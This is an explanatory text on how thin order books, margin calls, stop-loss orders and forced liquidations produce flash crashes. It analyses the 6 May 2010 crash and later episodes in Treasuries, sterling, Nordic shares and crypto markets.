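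Lenders tend to ask for more margin when prices are already swinging. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen showed in 2009 how these margin increases connect forced selling with the withdrawal of market makers, who also trade on borrowed money. When their funding tightens, market makers have to post fewer orders, often in several markets at once. With fewer orders in the book, prices swing more, and lenders may respond by asking for still more margin.

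Stop-loss orders can cause a similar chain of sales without any borrowing. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level, at which point it usually becomes a market order. Other traders normally can't see it until then, so the visible depth doesn't include it.

In the full order book from the first section, the sale of 550 shares stopped at 9.95 and left bids for 50 shares at that price and 300 at 9.80. Suppose one investor has a stop-loss order for 100 shares at 9.95 and another has one for 250 shares at 9.90. The first sale triggers the order at 9.95, which takes the last 50 shares bid for at that price and 50 at 9.80. That trade triggers the second order, which takes the remaining 250. No bids are left, although only one person decided to sell that day. The second investor set the stop at 9.90 but received 9.80, because a stop-loss order fixes when the sale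 happens but not the price.

### What normally stops the loop

A wide spread attracts new orders, because market makers can earn more on each share. Bargain hunters also start to buy. Bouchaud (2010) argues in *The endogenous dynamics of markets* that the orders visible in a book are only a small part of what people are willing to trade. Most potential buyers have no orders in the book when a fall begins, and have to notice the fall before they buy.

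Novotny tested how much such buyers matter by varying whether simulated traders post orders around a share's underlying value or its current price. In *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (2026), market makers pulled out of a calm market because another market was in trouble. This thinned the book but did not start a crisis while the other traders kept bidding near the underlying value. In the third part of the series, a burst of outside selling hit a similar market whose investors had a leverage of 8. The investors breached their margins 89 times during the burst and never afterwards, and the price recovered. When traders posted all their orders around the current price instead, breaches occurred throughout the run without any outside shock, and one side of the book was empty 66% of the time.

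These results seem to conflict with those of Fosset and colleagues, whose simulated order book emptied through cancellations alone. A likely reason is that new orders in their model arrive around the current best prices, so nothing pulls a falling price back. Novotny also found no sharp threshold. With leverage at 8, the share of runs that reached a crisis rose gradually from 25% to 100% as the pull of the underlying value on the price weakened. His rough estimate of the branching ratio for margin breaches never exceeded 0.45, even where a crisis was certain. This is another reason to doubt the ratio as a warning signal. Both models are simplified, and neither reproduces a particular crash.

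Recovery also depends on how quickly new orders can arrive. Fosset and colleagues show this in a simpler model that tracks only the spread. Outside events widen the spread at some rate, each widening triggers n more on average, and traders narrow the spread at a fixed maximum rate. Triggering multiplies the number of widenings by 1/(1 − n). If traders can narrow the spread twice as fast as outside events alone would widen it, they keep up only while n is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the spread keeps growing even though each chain of triggered widenings eventually dies out. If traders respond faster as the spread widens, they can keep up at any n below 1.

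Real traders are often slow to narrow a spread after it widens. Ponzi, Lillo and Mantegna, in *Market reaction to temporary liquidity crises and the permanent market impact*, studied 71 large London shares during 2002 and found that spreads widened in a few big jumps and narrowed in many small steps. A trader who improves on the best price by a single tick already gets first place in the queue, so the only reason to offer more is the risk that someone else will. On average, the excess spread halved each time the elapsed time grew by a factor of four to six. The paper cites an earlier study that found slow recovery on the New York Stock Exchange but not on Nasdaq.

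In the example where market makers hold back 20% of depth per tick, the slide would level off if half the missing orders came back before each new sale. If the sales came faster, the same orders would arrive too late. Hardiman and colleagues found that the fastest reactions in the E-mini sped up roughly in line with computer chips between 1998 and 2011. A person still needs minutes to work out whether a price has fallen because of bad news or a thin order book.

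## What caused the crash of 6 May 2010?

The steepest part of the crash lasted less than five minutes. Two US regulators published a joint report on its causes almost five months later, on 30 September 2010. They were the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. They traced the crash to the E-mini, the S&P 500 futures contract that the branching-ratio studies also used. One contract was then worth about $55,000. In their account, a single large automated sale hit a market that was already short of buyers. Most later accounts, including those that reject this explanation, start from it.

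### From the first sale to the recovery

Share prices had been falling all day on worries about Greek government debt, and order books were thinner than usual. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a group of mutual funds started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund company. Selling futures would protect its large portfolio of shares if prices fell further.

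The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. It produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year. The same seller had carried out a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months, but had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

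| New York time | E-mini price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1127.75 | The sale begins |
| 2:45:27 | 1070.00, then 1062.00 | The price has fallen 5.1% and drops again |
| 2:45:28 | 1056.00 | The exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | 1056.75 | Trading resumes |
| 2:45:38 | – | A rapid climb begins |
| 3:06:00 | 1123.75 | The price is almost back where it started |

These prices come from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2011). About half of the fall came in the four minutes from 2:41, when the E-mini lost roughly 3%. By 2:45:28, the waiting bids totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth that morning. At the average pace of trading earlier that week, sellers would have used them up in about eleven seconds.

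The exchange's computers were set to stop matching orders for five seconds if stop-loss orders were about to move the price more than 6 index points in one jump. On 6 May the next trade would have been 6.5 points lower, so matching stopped. Traders could still post, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does each morning. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. The price stayed about level for another five seconds, then rose. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though nobody can know where the price would have gone without it.

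By then the selling had reached the stock market. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, had been buying the cheap E-mini contracts and selling either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved so fast that the data might be wrong, and market makers withdrew, as in the loop described in the last section.

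Some shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Small investors' stop-loss orders reached order books where almost the only bids left were stub quotes, placeholder orders that market makers post at absurd prices when they don't want to trade. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for a cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled those trades but let smaller price moves stand, so an investor who had sold at half price had to accept the loss. By 3:08, most prices had recovered.

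### The loop inside the sell program

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary published the day after the regulators' report, points out that limiting the sale to 9% of volume created a feedback loop in which the program's own sales raised the volume and the higher volume made it sell faster. Such a limit looks cautious because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers.

The strength of this loop depends on how often other traders resell what they buy from the program. Suppose unrelated trading amounts to B contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands m more times within that minute. If the program sells S(t) contracts in minute t, it sells the following number in the next minute:

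S(t+1) = 0.09 × [B + (1 + m) · S(t)]

Each contract the program sells therefore leads it to sell 0.09(1 + m) more a minute later. This number is equivalent to the branching ratio. If it is below 1, the program's sales level off at 0.09B/[1 − 0.09(1 + m)] a minute, but if it is above 1, they keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell. In the table, B is 10,000.

| Resales per contract, m | Further sales per contract sold | Program's eventual sales per minute |
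|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 989 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1,636 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 4,737 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 9,000 |
| 11 | 1.08 | no limit |

The threshold is just over ten resales. The example is simplified, and the true number of resales must have varied from moment to moment, but the regulators found a burst of this kind of trading. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had before. They were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. A program that uses only volume data can't distinguish this from real demand.

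A program selling 9% of volume would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken well over two hours to finish if trading had continued at the previous three days' average of about 99 contracts a second. The actual program sold its first 35,000 contracts in about 13 minutes, or roughly 2,600 a minute. Other investors were also trading heavily that afternoon, so the program's sales explain only part of the increase in volume.

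### What the high-frequency traders did

Anyone can buy data on the prices and sizes of trades, but those data do not identify the traders. Andrei Kirilenko, then at the CFTC, and three colleagues had the exchange's audit trail for 3 to 6 May. For every E-mini trade, it gave the buyer's and seller's accounts, the time to the second, and which of the two had an order waiting in the book. The regulators based part of their account of the crash on an early draft of the Kirilenko study, so the two are not independent evidence.

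In the version accepted by the *Journal of Finance* in 2016, Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Intermediaries buy and sell throughout the day but hold little at any time. On average over the three days before the crash, an intermediary's closing position could be no more than 5% of the volume it traded that day, and its position during the day could differ only slightly from the closing one. The 16 most active intermediaries are the high-frequency traders, and the rest are market makers. Fundamental buyers and sellers end the day with a net purchase or sale of at least 15% of the volume they traded. Small traders trade fewer than ten contracts, and the remaining accounts are opportunistic traders.

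| Category | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The high-frequency traders bought at first, while the fundamental sellers sold. But over the four days, the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further as they sold. The market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause.

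This selling was normal for the high-frequency traders, who tended to sell to the last bids at the best price and then place their own bids at the next price down. In the three days before the crash, they made 34% of all sales to waiting bids at the best price, but 55% of those sales in the last 100 contracts before that price fell. After it fell, they made only 15% of such sales and supplied 38% of the bids that others sold to.

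In a calm market, this habit does little more than bring a price change forward by a few milliseconds, but when sellers far outnumber buyers, it can help to clear one queue of buy orders after another. The 2014 version of the paper argues that faster clearing also makes high-frequency traders act faster, and that their habit raises costs for slower market makers, who may then keep too little capacity to absorb a large sale.

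Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the link between price changes and traders' holdings changed during the crash. In an ordinary second when the price rose by one tick, the high-frequency traders as a group bought about 32 contracts and the market makers sold about 14. While the price fell, the link stayed much the same for the high-frequency traders but changed significantly for the market makers.

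The wording of the paper's often-quoted verdict on high-frequency traders varies between versions. In 2011, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders "did not trigger" the crash, but that their responses to the heavy selling "exacerbated market volatility". The 2014 version said the traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by insisting on trading immediately, ahead of others. The journal version leaves out the claim that these traders made the crash worse. It reports that their trading pattern did not change, and warns that comparing their holdings with prices can't establish cause, since each affects the other.

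The evidence that high-frequency traders did not start the crash is stronger than the evidence about how much they worsened it. Their holdings were so small that, according to the 2011 version, they could neither have caused the fall nor prevented it without trading very differently. Their final sale of 2,000 contracts probably pushed the price down, because so few bids were left. But the audit trail doesn't show how far the price would have fallen if they had kept those contracts.

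### Was the sale large enough?

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the regulators' focus on one customer. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. The company called the sale legitimate hedging and said all its safeguards had worked as designed.

The program's sales are better compared with the number of contracts other traders were willing to keep than with total volume, which rises each time traders pass the same contract along. During the 13 minutes of the fall, according to the 2011 version of the audit-trail study, fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts roughly equaled the difference. High-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000, so opportunistic traders had to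 take most of the rest. Many of these traders were probably arbitrageurs, who sold shares at the same time.

The exchange did have a point, though, because more than half of the fundamental selling came from other investors. Without them, the program might well have found enough buyers. The program also sold its remaining 40,000 contracts after the pause, when the price was mostly rising. In the 23 minutes of recovery, fundamental sellers sold even more than before, over 110,000 contracts, but fundamental buyers bought as many. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the crash unless we also explain why those buyers arrived late. They were probably late because they were people or slower programs that had to notice the low price first.

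### A break between the two markets

An arbitrageur who buys the E-mini and sells SPY connects sellers of the E-mini with buyers of SPY. If arbitrageurs stop, a large seller of futures has to find all its buyers in the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that this happened on 6 May.

Yueshen explains their evidence for general readers in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. Just before the crash, prices for the same shares diverged across exchanges, and the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. The E-mini then recovered more slowly than SPY. When the gap was widest, sellers offered the E-mini at more than 1% below what buyers bid for SPY. Arbitrageurs would normally have closed such a gap almost at once.

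The large seller did most of its selling in the minutes after the link broke. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the contracts. On this view, the fund company was a victim of the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that investors might get three to ten minutes' warning from a measure of how far prices differ between exchanges.

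This account seems to contradict the regulators', in which arbitrage carried the selling from futures to shares. The two can both be true if arbitrageurs traded normally at first and stopped later. Why they stopped is less clear. A technical fault could have cut the link between the markets, but arbitrageurs may also have left because prices were moving too fast to trade safely, in which case the break was as much a result of the fall as a cause of it. The five-second pause in E-mini trading also separated the markets briefly, because shares kept trading. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and the events of one afternoon can't support a much stronger claim.

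### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, the US Justice Department charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with fraud and market manipulation. It also accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by posting orders one intends to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. Chiodo and Müller, among others, partly blame him for the crash.

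Prosecutors alleged that on 6 May Sarao used a modified trading program to keep about $200 million of sell orders in the E-mini book. The program replaced or changed the orders about 19,000 times so that nobody would trade with them, before he cancelled them. Such orders can affect the price without trading, because traders who watch the imbalance in the book may sell or withdraw their bids. The CFTC said that Sarao was significantly responsible for the order imbalance that day.

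His guilty plea establishes that he broke the law, but not that his orders caused the crash. They amounted to roughly 3,600 contracts, about a tenth of what the fund company's program sold during the fall. He had been spoofing since 2009, and the market had not crashed on the other days. According to the charges, he also withdrew the orders at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and removing sell orders should make the price more likely to rise. He may have weakened the market by helping to thin out the bids earlier in the afternoon, but there is little evidence that his orders were necessary for the crash.

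### Did the flow of orders give a warning?

Researchers call the flow of orders toxic when market makers run a high risk of trading with better-informed people. In 2011, David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara applied a measure of toxicity called VPIN to the day of the crash. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume and averages the imbalance in the most recent ones:

VPIN = average of |buy volume − sell volume| / bucket volume

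"Buy volume" means trades that the buyer started, and "sell volume" means those that the seller started. If sellers started 700 of a bucket's 1,000 trades and buyers started 300, that bucket contributes 0.4. Easley and his colleagues found abnormally high values of the measure in the hours before the crash and proposed it as a warning signal. If market makers were already losing money to better-informed sellers, those losses would explain their withdrawal even without a large sale.

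In 2014, Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this. They found that VPIN reached its record high after the crash, not before it, and that it mostly reflected how busy trading was. Once they allowed for volume and recent volatility, VPIN was of little use in predicting what would happen next.

Much of the dispute is over how to determine whether the buyer or the seller started a trade. A later version of the measure infers this from price changes. If the price falls by one standard deviation over a short interval, the formula counts 84% of the volume as sales and 16% as purchases, an imbalance of 0.68, regardless of who started the trades. After a fall of two standard deviations, the imbalance is 0.95. Large price moves therefore raise the reading automatically. When Andersen and Bondarenko instead classified trades by comparing them with the best bid and ask at the time, the measure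 behaved in nearly the opposite way.

Easley and his colleagues replied that who started a trade is a poor guide to who has information, because an informed seller can post a limit order and wait. The large seller of 6 May is a reasonable example. The data firm Nanex argued that the seller never sent an order that traded immediately, though Kirilenko and colleagues note that Menkveld and Yueshen found half the seller's orders were limit orders and half were market orders. But this defence doesn't show that VPIN works as an alarm, which has to go off before the event and stay off on most other busy days. Andersen and Bondarenko's results cast doubt on whether VPIN does either.

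### Why investigators needed to know who traded

The day after the regulators' report, Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". IESE's *Market liquidity* (2026) still concludes that no single event fully explains the crash. There is fairly broad agreement that many investors wanted to sell, that bids almost disappeared, and that high-frequency traders did not start the fall. There is still dispute over whether the large sale was decisive and how much broken arbitrage and spoofing mattered.

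Tomašev and colleagues' statement that trading algorithms triggered the crash is therefore misleading unless it refers to the fund company's program. That program was simple and ran as instructed. A person had chosen to sell and had approved a rule that ignored the price. Hammond and colleagues' account better describes the role of the fast traders, whom many people blamed. They probably made an existing fall worse.

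The E-mini's public feed could not have shown this, because it gave the prices and sizes of trades and the orders waiting near the current price but did not identify the traders. Sixteen firms trading contracts among themselves would look much like thousands of investors buying and selling. Only account numbers showed that the high-frequency traders had traded tens of thousands of contracts and kept almost none, or that the fundamental buyers arrived after the pause.

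Even the audit trail recorded only trades, not cancelled orders, so it could not show when market makers removed their bids, and Sarao's unfilled orders did not appear in it. Finding such orders requires a record of every order message and the account behind it. After the first results appeared, the CFTC closed academic access to the relevant data, and Kirilenko and colleagues could not estimate how much the fastest traders' behaviour had cost the market makers.

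## Did other crashes follow the same course?

Investigators have examined several sudden crashes since 2010, and none repeated the whole sequence of 6 May. The order book was thin in all four cases below, but each had a different trigger.

| Event | Trigger | Size of the move | Duration | Who withdrew | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | Unknown; weak sales figures an hour earlier | Ten-year yield down 0.16 points, so prices rose | 12 minutes, there and back | Fast firms posted smaller orders; banks widened spreads and at times offered nothing for sale | Unclear; large sell orders came into view at the turn |
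| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Heavy selling around midnight in London | 9–10% against the dollar | About 40 seconds down, mostly reversed within ten minutes | Banks and other dealers | New bids after about two and a half minutes |
| Nordic shares, 2 May 2022 | One trader's typing error | 6.5–8% | About seven minutes | Nobody on record; a UK holiday kept many traders away | Probably the bank's own controls, and new buyers |
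| Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025 | Announcement of US tariffs | Bitcoin down about 14.5% from the day's high, some small tokens far more | Most forced selling within 40 minutes | Market makers | Unclear; the most vulnerable positions were gone |

In the October 2025 crypto crash, the order book became thin mostly after prices had started to fall, while in the other crashes it was thin beforehand. In every crash except the Nordic one in 2022, many traders also had a similar reason to trade at once, such as a news report, a stop-loss order or a loan that their collateral no longer covered. Borrowed money was the main factor in the crypto crash but had no known role in the Nordic one.

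### Who pulled back in 2014 and 2016

The 2014 event was a flash crash in reverse, in which the price of US government debt jumped and then fell most of the way back within minutes. Traders follow this debt through the yield on the ten-year Treasury note, which is the annual return to someone who buys at today's price. The yield falls when the price rises. Between 9:33 and 9:39 a.m. in New York, it dropped from 2.02% to 1.86%, which means the price rose by roughly 1.4%. By 9:45 the yield was back at 1.99%.

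Five US agencies, including the Treasury and the New York Fed, reported in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015) that they had found no news in those twelve minutes and no order of unusual size. Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30, and the yield had fallen 0.11 percentage points in 25 minutes, although a surprise of that size would normally move it by about 0.02. Funds that had borrowed to bet on rising interest rates were also closing those bets, which pushed yields down further. Depth shrank over the next hour, to about 20% of its usual level between 9:30 and 9:45.

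The fast trading firms cut the size of their orders but kept their bids and asks close together. While the price rose, they supplied about 80% of the depth near the best prices in the market for the notes themselves. Banks moved their orders far from the best prices, and for short periods offered almost nothing for sale. Trading never stopped, and the platforms cancelled no trades afterwards.

The same group of fast firms also did most of the aggressive buying. The five agencies found that some individual trading programs sold to aggressive buyers throughout, while others bought as the price rose, adding to their existing holdings. The two kinds of program offset each other, so the firms' total position hardly changed. An average for "fast traders" can therefore hide the difference between programs that calm a market and programs that push its price further.

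The price turned at about 9:39, just as several large sell orders became visible in futures on the 30-year bond. Traders had posted them earlier, but the public feed for these futures shows only the ten best prices on each side, so the orders didn't appear until the price came near. Most of them never traded. The timing suggests that seeing the orders was enough to change other traders' behaviour, though it could be a coincidence.

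The agencies also noticed that, shortly before the jump, a few firms that hardly traded that day cancelled a very large number of orders far from the current price. Messages arrived at up to 40 per millisecond, and the exchange's matching system fell behind, which delayed everyone's orders. Investigators could not tell whether this affected the price, but some programs watch for such delays and trade differently when they detect them.

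Sterling fell much faster two years later. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) uses data from a platform that handles 5 to 10% of trading between the pound and the dollar. In the minute before the crash, about £60 million of orders were waiting near the best prices. The pound then fell 1.8% in fifteen seconds, starting at seven minutes past midnight. The paper's model of how prices normally respond to orders implied a fall of between 1.03% and 2.87%, so the amount of selling could explain this part of the crash.

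Two seconds later, almost no bids were left, and trades took place at widely spaced prices. The pound fell by nearly 10% in total, more than three times the model's highest estimate. Most of the fall therefore came from a lack of buyers, as in the thin order book described in the first section.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, published a summary of the official inquiry as *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017). The summary lists several causes, including the time of day, stop-loss orders, and sales by firms that needed to hedge options. Staff on duty also knew less about which trading algorithms suited the conditions.

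An automatic pause in sterling futures may have made the crash worse. Noss and colleagues explain that some market makers use the futures price as a guide when they quote prices for the currency itself, so the pause may have removed that guide while the main market stayed open. A similar pause in 2010 seems to have helped, but it stopped trading in the contract where the selling was concentrated.

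Banks that act as dealers withdrew fastest in the sterling flash crash. *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined about 30,000 trades in sterling-dollar derivatives that dealers arrange directly with clients and each other. Dealers' trading fell from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million, while the share of trading by hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders rose from 35% to 98%. Much of that rise reflects the dealers' withdrawal, though the FCA also credits the other firms with stepping in to supply some liquidity.

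Dealers could hedge only 31% of their client trades, which discouraged trading in both the derivatives and the currency. The FCA calls this a negative feedback loop because its effects were bad, but technically it is positive feedback. The FCA estimates that the loop made liquidity in the currency market 12% worse, a fairly small effect compared with the collapse in dealers' trading.

Fifteen seconds was long enough for software to react. Sinclair (2019) points out in *Anatomy of flash events* that traders could have made thousands of trades in that time, and that the fall began on several platforms within microseconds. In January 2019, a similar crash in the dollar against the yen took about six minutes to reach its low.

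### A typing error and a false tweet

The Nordic crash began on 2 May 2022, when a trader at Citigroup in London tried to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed the value into the field for the number of units. The order-entry system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, which implies that one unit was worth about $7,650. The *Final Notice* (2024), in which the FCA fined the bank £27.8 million, describes the error.

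A pop-up window listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode the warnings that the system allowed traders to override. Fixed limits blocked $255 billion of the basket, and a program began selling the other $189 billion in small pieces scheduled over the rest of the day. It had sold $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order.

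That was less than 1% of the $189 billion but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell all day. According to Nasdaq Stockholm (2024), share indices fell about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden, and recovered after roughly seven minutes. The recovery probably came before the trader cancelled the order. By the end, other controls inside the bank had suspended orders worth $163 billion, which may have mattered more than the cancellation.

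British traders were on holiday that day, and BloombergQuint's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reported that liquidity was about a quarter below normal. The exchange's disciplinary committee concluded that the trader's actions and the bank's poor controls were the main cause. Programs that follow price trends may have sold too, but a very large sale into a thin market can explain much of the fall without any feedback loop.

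US shares fell on 23 April 2013 because of a different kind of mistake, a false news report. Hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a large news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share indices dropped by about 1% within a few minutes, briefly taking some $136 billion off the value of the companies in the S&P 500. Prices recovered within minutes as AP and the White House denied the story.

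Some trading firms already ran programs that scanned headlines and social media for alarming words. The speed of the fall suggests that these programs were among the first to sell, though people were reading the same tweet and could have sold too. In a correlated response like this one, programs can all sell at once without reacting to one another or malfunctioning. Firms that had written their software independently could still make the same mistake because they trusted the same source.

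In the 2022 Nordic crash, by contrast, the selling came from one firm and no false signal was involved. Prices might have followed a similar pattern in both crashes, with a steep fall and a quick recovery. But a limit on the size of one firm's orders would have prevented the Nordic crash and done little to prevent the one that followed the tweet.

### Forced selling in October 2025

The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 comes closest to the chain of forced sales described earlier, because exchanges had automated nearly every step. Most of the trading was in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. Chitra (2025) reports in *Autodeleveraging* that some exchanges let traders hold positions worth up to 125 times their own money, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share-index futures in Chicago.

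Crypto exchanges call this forced selling "liquidation." Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of Bitcoin futures. A 10% fall in the price would use up the $1,000, so the exchange's software sells the contracts after a fall of, say, 9%.

If the price drops too quickly, it may have fallen 12% before the software can sell. The loss is then $1,200, or $200 more than the trader put up. Exchanges keep insurance funds for such shortfalls. When the fund runs out, they can close the winning positions of traders who had bet on a fall and use some of those profits to cover the gap, which is called autodeleveraging. Most large exchanges rank these traders by profit multiplied by leverage and start with the highest.

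An exchange can interrupt the chain of sales by closing a winning trader's position against a losing trader's, which removes both without sending another sale to the order book. But if a firm that owns Bitcoin holds a bet against it as insurance, closing that bet during a crash leaves the Bitcoin unprotected and gives the firm a reason to sell.

Donald Trump's announcement of a 100% tariff on Chinese imports triggered the crash. Bitcoin fell from a high of $122,574 that Friday to a low of $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. The token ATOM briefly dropped from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Bitcoin recovered only part of its loss by the next day, so the event was partly a flash crash and partly an ordinary crash.

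According to Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained*, Binance said that the news and heavy borrowing started the fall, and that market makers made it worse by withdrawing. Some tokens that traders had pledged as collateral also fell sharply on Binance itself, which led to further liquidations. Binance said about three-quarters of the day's liquidations happened before one of these tokens, USDe, lost its usual value there.

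Outsiders can see much more on Hyperliquid, an exchange that records every position and forced trade on a public blockchain. It used autodeleveraging more than 40 times in about ten minutes, closing positions that Chitra estimates were worth $2.1 billion. He calculates that the exchange took between $45 million and $51.7 million more of the winners' profits than it needed. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that an early wave mainly affected smaller tokens such as PUMP and FARTCOIN, and that a larger one minutes later mainly affected Bitcoin, Ether and two other major coins.

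These records also allow a direct estimate of the branching ratio. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, multiplied two quantities:

branching ratio = price fall per dollar of forced sales × dollars of forced sales per unit of price fall

In the first half hour, from 20:50 UTC, $100 million of forced sales accompanied a price fall of about 0.33%. A fall of that size triggered about $19.5 million of further forced sales, so the ratio of further sales to initial sales was about 0.2. Over the next fifty minutes, the same amount of selling moved the price six times as far, but so few vulnerable positions were left that the ratio dropped to 0.14. On these figures, each forced sale led to few others, and the crash was mainly one large shock that hit positions already close to their limits.

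The ratio stayed low partly because the exchange's backstop, not the order book, took about 63% of forced selling after 20:50. In the worst minute, the backstop took $576 million of the $641 million that had to be sold.

There are two reasons to treat the result with caution. Garcia Seuma supports it by comparing $644 million of forced sales on the order book in the first half hour with $733 million over the whole crash, which implies a ratio of about 0.12. This comparison counts all the forced sales in the first half hour as the original shock, so it would miss a chain reaction that started and ended within that time. The estimated price sensitivity for that half hour is also lower than on the previous, calmer day, even though the exchange's quoted cost of trading at least tripled during the crash.

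A larger gap is that the estimate covers only one exchange. A forced sale on Hyperliquid can lower the price on Binance and cause liquidations there, which then lower the price on Hyperliquid again. The ratio for all exchanges together could be much higher. Garcia Seuma's earlier paper *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) explains that Binance no longer publishes its detailed liquidation records, so nobody can repeat the calculation with its public data.

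### How much did exchanges liquidate?

The usual figure is just over $19 billion in 24 hours, which *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) calls the largest one-day total in crypto history. *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds*, by the data company Amberdata, counts $9.89 billion in 14 hours, of which $6.93 billion came in 40 minutes. The shorter period probably explains little of the difference, since so much of the selling happened in those 40 minutes. The two totals may cover different exchanges.

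Both liquidation totals could be too low. The Unhashed Newsletter reported that Jeff Yan, a co-founder of Hyperliquid, complained that Binance's public feed includes only one liquidation per second, even when hundreds happen at once. Yan runs a competitor and had an interest in saying so, but he was citing Binance's own documentation. CoinGlass, which collects these figures, also said the real total was probably much higher.

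The value of open contracts fell from $217 billion to $123 billion overnight, according to CoinDesk data in Cryptonewz (2025). That drop of $94 billion is about five times the reported liquidations of $19 billion. Falling prices account for part of the drop, and many traders must have closed positions by choice, but forced closings could still have totaled well over $19 billion.

Cryptonews' *$19B Crypto Liquidations Didn't Mean $19B in Losses* points out that the $19 billion measures the size of the positions that exchanges closed, not the amount that traders lost. A trader who put up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of futures adds about $10,000 to the total but normally loses no more than the $1,000.

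Smaller events of this kind are common in crypto markets. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, searched Bitcoin futures data from June 2020 to December 2024 for falls of more than 3% within five minutes. They kept 66, and 43 of those met their test for a rebound of at least half the fall, which is about nine rebounds a year in a single contract.

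### Price spikes too short for people to see

Far shorter crashes happen in shares. In a 2013 paper, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 sudden falls and rises in US share prices between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the market. In each one, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds.

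Johnson and colleagues found that the pattern of these events changed when they lasted about a second or less, which is too short a time for people to react. They interpreted this as a transition to trading only among machines. In their model, many programs choose from a small number of strategies, so large groups of them often make the same trade at once.

In 2012, Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon proposed a more ordinary cause, the intermarket sweep order. US rules generally forbid an exchange to fill an order at a worse price than the best one available at another exchange. A trader in a hurry can use an intermarket sweep order, which lets the exchange skip this check because the trader is already sending orders to the best prices elsewhere. The rules protect only the best price at each exchange, not orders at worse prices.

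Suppose two exchanges have these bids for the same share:

| Bid price | Shares wanted on exchange A | Shares wanted on exchange B |
|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 0 | 400 |
| 9.95 | 100 | 0 |
| 9.80 | 100 | 0 |

A trader wants to sell 400 shares immediately. Selling 100 on exchange B satisfies the rule, and the trader can send the other 300 to exchange A, where the last 100 sell at 9.80. The price on exchange A instantly falls 2%, while buyers on exchange B still want 400 shares at 9.99. A more patient trader would have received at least 9.99 for every share.

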